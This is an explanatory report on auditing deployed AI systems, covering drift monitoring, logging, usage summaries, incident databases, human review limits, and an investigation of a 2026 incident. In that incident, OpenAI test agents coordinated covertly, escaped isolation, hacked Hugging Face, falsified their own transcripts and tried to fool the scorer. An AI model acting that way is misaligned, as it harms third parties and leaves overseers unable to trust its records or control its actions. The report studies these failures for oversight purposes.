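| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often recruiters overrule the tool |
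| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of CVs with hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Monthly impact ratio for women |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Share of local applicants whom every employer using the tool rejects |

Some of the gaps Rao and colleagues found affect all six categories. There are no trusted standards for monitoring, and participants said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Each organisation also sees only part of the system. The CV vendor may not know what employers do with its model's scores, and employers may not know how the model produces them. Employers also may not know if recruiters paste CVs into a chatbot on their personal accounts.

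Information sharing is also immature. The report notes that no central body exists to receive reports of serious flaws, and participants complained that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents.

### Detecting drift without the answers

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a system handles, or in how those data relate to the correct answer. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three types:

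- **Covariate drift** is a change in the inputs. For example, more people changing careers might apply.
- **Prior probability shift** is a change in how common each outcome is. A larger share of applicants might be suitable after a rival company closes.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If the job changes, a CV that used to predict success may no longer do so.

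If a company soon learns whether its system's decisions were right, it can track the error rate and detect any drift that makes the system less accurate. But in fraud detection, for example, that information arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). An employer might learn only after a six-month probation whether someone was a good hire, and it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

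While they wait, companies can check whether the inputs or scores have changed. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). For each band of scores, the company takes the new share minus the old share and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the results:

| Score | Share of applicants at release | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
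|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 41–70 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 71–100 | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |

The total is 0.24. Companies commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate. The employer would investigate, and might find that a better job advertisement had attracted stronger applicants and that the tool was just as accurate as before.

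The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the employer hires 100 people a month through the tool, and 80 of them normally pass probation. In January the job changes, and from then on only 65 of each month's hires will pass. The same kinds of people apply and get the same scores, so the PSI stays at zero. By the time the first results arrive in July, the employer has hired 600 people, and about 90 more of them will fail than would have before the change.

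Another method estimates the tool's accuracy from the confidence of its predictions. If the tool gives 100 new hires an average 80% chance of success, the method predicts that 80 will succeed. It would still predict 80 after the job changed, because the tool's confidence reflects the old job. Solozobov points out that such estimates typically become too optimistic just when the company most needs accurate ones.

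Experiments confirm this blind spot. Solozobov introduced artificial drift into a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of indicators that didn't need the correct answers always detected drift that changed the inputs, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. In a simulation for *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without the answers gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to the answers raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the answers were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health care, it raised no alarm during the simulation.

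False alarms are also common because, with enough data, even a trivial change is statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection* describes a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to flag only harmful changes, but its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied between runs.

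A company that wants to detect concept drift therefore has to find out the right answers for some cases. The employer could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of all applicants each month without seeing the tool's scores. Their judgements would be imperfect, but they would be available within days and cover people the employer didn't hire.

### What developers log

An auditor can check past behaviour only if someone recorded it. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 open-source projects, all of which used software libraries for purposes such as fairness, privacy or explainability. They found 2,937 relevant lines of code that write to a log, and classified a sample of 340:

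| What the line records | Share |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Foalem and colleagues found no line that recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability, even though the projects had installed tools to calculate such measures. They also emailed 2,735 contributors, but only 22 replied, too few to draw much of a conclusion about developers in general. One respondent blamed a lack of commitment from management.

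An auditor can calculate an impact ratio that wasn't logged if the log contains each applicant's score and the employer has kept a record of their sex. So the study doesn't show that these systems are impossible to audit. Open-source projects may also log less than commercial products do. But if the developer kept only debugging messages, nobody can calculate the ratio later.

Fuller logs are harder to share. They may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Removing names doesn't always make the logs anonymous, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them.

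### Summaries in place of logs

One compromise is to publish patterns of use without the conversations behind them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A language model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software groups conversations on similar topics, and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
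3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which would have been hard to spot from single conversations.

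Clio is less useful for finding rare harms. If it required at least 50 conversations per group and only 12 contained the same dangerous advice, it might drop them or put them in a broader, harmless-looking group. The published study also excluded business customers, so it would not have covered an employer's recruitment agent.

The system's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that private information can leak despite layered protections of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that let outside researchers study usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit, in which the auditors failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider the skilled, motivated attackers that wider access makes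 more likely.

### Incident databases and the press

Public databases collect cases where an AI system has reportedly caused harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare two of the best known. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when they wrote. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. The monitor uses language models to sort news stories automatically and groups them within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can appear as a new incident.

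An incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it. The report must then be found and judged to be within the database's scope. If each of these six steps let through half of the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would get in. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is far more likely to get in than a hard-to-notice penalty for certain postcodes in a credit-scoring model used where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly points out that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single event to report.

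Raw counts can therefore mislead. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases where a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase. They then estimated the number of such conversations in the United States from usage data and figures published by OpenAI, including its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:

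| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations where users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations where the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, total harm rose by about two-thirds while the average conversation became safer. The estimates are rough, because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. The number of database entries is also a poor guide to total harm, because some entries describe one person's suicide and others summarise many cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 12 entries for 2025 cover between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Nearly all of these cases come from two entries, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI. Even the higher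 figure is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million bad responses.

### What companies report

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they report very little publicly. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could match, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

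The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news. The disclosure rules concern risks that matter to investors, so these omissions don't show that companies broke the law, but they do make the filings a poor record of harm to other people.

The misuse reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of cases reported depends on how much a company invests in detection. A company that hired more investigators could report more misuse even while misuse was falling. Mandatory reports to regulators should catch some of what companies leave out, but if the details stay confidential, outside researchers can't analyse the causes, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

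### When monitoring becomes audit evidence

Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report leaves the question open. As with test results, monitoring data become audit evidence once an independent auditor has checked them and judged them against a criterion. Suppose the CV vendor sends an auditor a monthly chart of pass rates for men and women. Solozobov's four measures of evidence quality suggest what the auditor should check:

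- **Completeness.** Does the number of applications in the vendor's log match the number that employers received?
- **Freshness.** Do the figures cover the version now in use?
- **Reliability.** Does the auditor get the same pass rates from the raw records?
- **Representativeness.** Do the figures include every employer and type of job, or only those where the tool does well?

If the vendor refuses access to the raw records, an auditor has only the vendor's word that the chart is accurate. Anthropic's usage summaries have the same limitation by design, because tracing them back to the conversations would defeat the privacy protections. An auditor could test the system with artificial conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues did, but this wouldn't show that Anthropic had included all the real ones.

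A company's own account can still be useful, especially when it is unflattering. OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent, so its figure is more credible than a claim that its chatbot is safe.

Incident reports, like tests, are better at disproving claims than at supporting them. If a vendor says its recruitment agent never contacts applicants' current employers, an absence of reports supports the claim only if applicants would have found out about any such contact, realised that an AI agent was responsible, and known where to report it.

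## What happened when investigators had to reconstruct the actions of 1,200 AI agents?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to cooperate without permission, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Three outside investigators later worked out much of what the agents had done and why. They had to use other AI agents to read most of the records, and they say they couldn't fully check the results. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked.

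### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

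From 8 July, agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in a shared software store. Some reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer, rather than for the answers. They had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the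 answers they had.

According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found evidence linking them to it, and announced this the following day.

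Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in May an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using such a board. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their work resembled an audit of OpenAI in most respects. But they worked from a list of questions instead of audit criteria, so they reached findings about the agents but did not judge whether OpenAI had met a standard.

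The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

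OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and it ended before agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. It had to request data from OpenAI because it couldn't search the company's systems itself. It also couldn't question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

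The investigators could always publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They state that they disclose any other redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

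### Three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice after the investigators explained what was missing from their data, and each visit changed what they could conclude:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full message board had arrived late on the last day |
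| 5–6 August | The same 285 | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read particular messages, how large projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out anything it hadn't thought to look for. It later found that this set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. For the third visit, it used a simple search for every agent that had interacted with the main message board, much as the investigators had proposed.

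The investigators missed the falsified records in their first search for deception. They found the records only because they kept working past the planned two days.

### The evidence and its gaps

The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They decoded about 4,500 of the files and inspected far fewer.

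To test whether the final set of transcripts was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. This is good evidence that few of the agents that posted were missing, although with one failure in 100, the true share of untraceable messages could still be as high as about 5%. The check can't detect agents that took part without posting.

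Most transcripts were incomplete. Some stopped early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's environment reset. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct this with the time and computing power available. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times of the actions in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are usually accurate enough to show which agent discovered something first, except in parts of a transcript where the agent rarely saw a clock.

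The falsified entries are the most serious problem for an auditor. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, were wrong in places about what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They expect the real number to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they found in other ways. They also can't rule out larger falsifications that left no trace.

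The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, not the people who might investigate them. This is only partly reassuring, since the scorer and the investigators would rely on the same kind of record. In their written reasoning, though, the agents openly discussed their plans to cheat, and the investigators found no sign that they had tried to disguise this reasoning.

The message board may also have been incomplete or altered. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the system that they could probably have edited it. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely.

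### How long would it take to read everything?

Wijk and colleagues say that most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Assuming an average of 2 million, 1,300 transcripts contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them, or about 65 years of full-time work.

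If the three investigators had read for 12 hours a day on all six days, they would have had 216 hours between them, enough to read about two transcripts. Reading all 1,300 in that time would have taken about 1,800 people.

The conclusion would hold even if the average length were overestimated by a factor of four, because transcripts of 500,000 tokens each would still take more than 32,000 hours to read. The 63,000 messages alone would take 525 hours at 30 seconds each. A reading speed of 250 words a minute is also optimistic for this material, which mixes code with clipped notes that agents wrote for one another.

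Reading a random sample in full would not have solved the problem either, because this incident depended on connections between agents. An auditor can learn from a few transcripts how often agents considered cheating, but not how their work was connected. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the team picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts would see an agent carrying out a request, without learning where the request came from or what it was for.

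### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

The team assigned most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed these agents to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, a rate at which reading 2.6 billion tokens once would take under seven minutes.

The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or tampering with records. For each search, AI analysts picked out passages, rated their importance from 1 to 5 and explained them. Other agents then studied the most striking passages, along with some chosen at random, and wrote up their conclusions. The human investigators read selected extracts and tried to check the main claims.

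In one search, investigators looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. This finding would be almost impossible to obtain by hand because it depends on searching everything, and it could be wrong if the search missed something.

The analysis used about $400,000 of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. This is expensive for six days' work, but 130,000 hours of human reading would cost $6.5 million at $50 an hour.

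Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution about the results. The first is that the AI analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these mistakes and expect that others remain.

The investigators also found that the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators therefore worry that their examples make the agents look better behaved, more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

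Finally, the AI analysts might have lied. The team used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the evidence, and that model was one of the two that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have. It would have been useful to have another company's model repeat some of the searches, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's model read its unreleased model's reasoning.

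Checking was difficult because the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and extracts rarely made sense without a lot of context. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches on the full set, including one for agents evading security checks. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI, and the reading-time calculation supports that claim.

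### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day, 26 August. It is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Only OpenAI's report covers the events in May, the missed alert in June and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In it, OpenAI also admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

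The investigators used OpenAI's data, and OpenAI relied partly on the investigators' findings, so agreement between their two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be. The disagreements are more informative, and two of them are important.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were more interested in how to fool the scorer. The difference affects what OpenAI should fix, because locking away the answers would do little to stop agents that can already produce them and want to hide how they did it.

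The reports also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI didn't observe the cases the investigators found. An auditor would want to know which, because in the second case OpenAI's monitors may also be reading false entries.

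OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't test this, because its fixes were outside their scope and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published.

### Was the investigation independent?

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident, so it matters whether readers can trust it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argues that nobody should regard the investigation as truly independent. The commenter praises the investigators but says their future access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and that OpenAI gained good publicity without facing real scrutiny.

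Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI makes a narrower criticism in an article by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He thinks the investigators did a good job but says they hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures, for example why the company carried on as usual after the early warnings.

The investigators concede part of the first criticism. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These concerns affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. They still call the exercise an "excellent precedent", because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they asked.

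The investigators contradicted OpenAI about the agents' motives and reported falsified records in OpenAI's own data, which is good evidence that the terms didn't dictate their findings. Calvin's criticism is harder to answer, because the investigators had agreed not to ask certain questions, and candour about the agents can't make up for that. Their report describes how the agents organised the attack, but readers must rely on OpenAI's account of most of what its staff knew beforehand.

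METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The agreement with OpenAI included neither. Whether the investigation sets a good precedent therefore depends on which parts of it other companies copy. The third visit, with its nearly complete data, would be a reasonable model for studying what agents did, unlike the original plan of two days with data selected by the company.

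### Why California required no report

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack hurt nobody, so the only one of the four situations covered by the law that could apply is a model deceiving its developer.

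That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but Arnold and Llerena thought ExploitGym arguably wasn't one, because it measures hacking ability. They were less sure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they considered the hardest condition to meet.

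They wrote in July, and the official spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception, although people could still argue about whether fooling an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer. It does less to settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't make a report depend on facts that only an investigation can establish.

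A mandatory report might have added little anyway, because the law asks for not much more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI announced the incident one day after making the connection. New York State and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their new laws would probably not cover a similar attack either. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

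A broader definition would have been more useful for the events before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software store. If that had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

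## Why do these methods assume review at human speed?

Auditors developed most of the methods described so far for organisations where people did the work, at a pace that other people could check. AI agents can act much faster than anyone can read. Periodic human review still works well for checking a company's governance and finding frequent faults, but it works badly for rare faults, for harm that builds up before the next audit, and when the main evidence is that somebody clicked "approve".

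Current practice relies on five assumptions:

1. The system stays the same between audits.
2. A sample represents the whole.
3. A person can read the evidence.
4. A named person approved each important act.
5. There is time to correct a fault.

All five are reasonable for company accounts, and each fails for AI systems under different conditions.

### Systems that change between audits

One weakness of the first audits of online platforms was that they used accounting methods, which suit procedures that stay the same until someone changes them. Some industries make companies report such changes. In aviation, according to Brundage and colleagues, an organisation must apply to have its certificate amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. These rules work if somebody knows a change has happened.

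An AI system can change without anyone deciding to change it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people adapt to a system's outputs, which changes the data it receives next. Vendors also add features to products that a company already uses, and participants in NIST's workshops said they struggled to check these features before launch. The company could promise to call the auditor back after any important change, but Brundage and colleagues note that experts don't yet agree on how big a change should trigger a new certification.

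The assumption is fairly safe for a fixed model that scores similar CVs every month, but much less safe for an agent that searches the web, remembers past tasks and runs on a model the vendor keeps updating.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose a recruitment company runs 1,000 agents day and night, and each acts once every 10 seconds. Together they take 8.64 million actions a day. A reviewer who checks one action a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so checking everything would take 18,000 reviewers.

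Suppose the reviewer checks 480 actions chosen at random and finds no faults. If a share *p* of all actions were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.62%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.62%, but that could still mean up to about 54,000 faulty actions among the 8.64 million taken each day.

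The same 480 checks would give almost the same limit on the rate of faulty decisions for a team of people who made 10,000 decisions a day as for the company's agents. But because the team would make fewer decisions, that limit would mean only about 60 faulty ones.

How well the sample works depends on how common the fault is:

| Faulty actions per day | Share of all actions | Chance that a sample of 480 contains at least one |
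|---|---|---|
| 86,400 | 1% | 99% |
| 8,640 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 864 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | About 0.0001% | 0.06% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten faulty actions, the company would have to check about 26% of the day's actions. That is 2.2 million checks, or a day's work for about 4,700 reviewers.

Random sampling also assumes that a fault is visible in a single action, which was not true of the Hugging Face attack.

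### Whether people can read the evidence

In their report for NIST, Rao and colleagues list "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" as a barrier to checking AI systems in use. Workshop participants also mentioned the cost of keeping a person in the loop. The right balance between automated and human-validated monitoring remained an open question, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. These were practitioners' opinions from 2025, but later experiments support them.

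The calculation above assumed that the reviewer recognises every fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 36 people, who each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

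Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, while the six beginners fixed 17%.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for anyone who reviews agents that are usually right.

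If the recruitment company's reviewer also recognised only 39% of faults and found none in a sample of 480 actions, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, instead of 0.6%, which is some 136,000 faulty actions a day. The reviewer might do better than that, because most single actions are easier to check than a programming task, but one minute per action may be too little time.

People find some faults much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, though it was only £0.75.

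A better display may not make reviewers much more accurate. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. For example, an agent could write 1,000 rejection letters in a few minutes, but a person checking whether each letter gave the true reason would have to reread 1,000 applications.

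### Approval by a named person

The law often expects a person to be able to correct a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two European examples, the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation and the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The paper points out that the models of oversight it compares assume a classifier that hands its output to a person. The CV-screening tool works this way, but a recruitment agent may already have sent the emails by the time a person sees its work.

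An approval is good evidence only if the reviewer had a real chance to refuse. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time, the authority to step in and some way to change the outcome.

Software development is the best place to study this, because each proposed change to the code, called a pull request, leaves a record of who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers up to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

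| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Too much work probably explains this decline better than too much trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those written with AI were as likely to get a human review as those written without it, and received about 9% more comments.

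Review may also weaken as people get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

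Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents improved and deserved more approvals. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' code in popular projects has warning signs of security problems no more often than people's code does. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' code is reviewed less often than people's, but the gap has been narrowing.

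These findings are reassuring about the code so far, but less so about review as a safeguard. Counting reversals misses faults that nobody noticed. The agents and automated checks may also have contributed more to the code's quality than the people who approved it. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said of colleagues who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

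An auditor who only confirmed that approvals existed would miss this decline. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it can also get worse with time, because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to judge it.

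### How long a fault lasts

A fault that appears at a random time waits six months on average for the next yearly audit. Suppose the fault makes one in 10,000 of the recruitment company's actions go wrong:

| Interval between audits | Average wait | Actions in that time | Faulty actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 1.6 billion | 158,000 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 394 million | 39,000 |
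| One week | 3.5 days | 30 million | 3,000 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 180,000 | 18 |

A person who made 100 decisions a day with the same fault rate would make one or two faulty decisions in six months. A yearly audit may be adequate for that person but far too slow for the agents.

The figures in the table also depend on the next audit finding the fault. If each yearly audit had a 50% chance of finding it, the average wait would be 18 months. Auditors then need time to write their report, and the company needs time to act on it.

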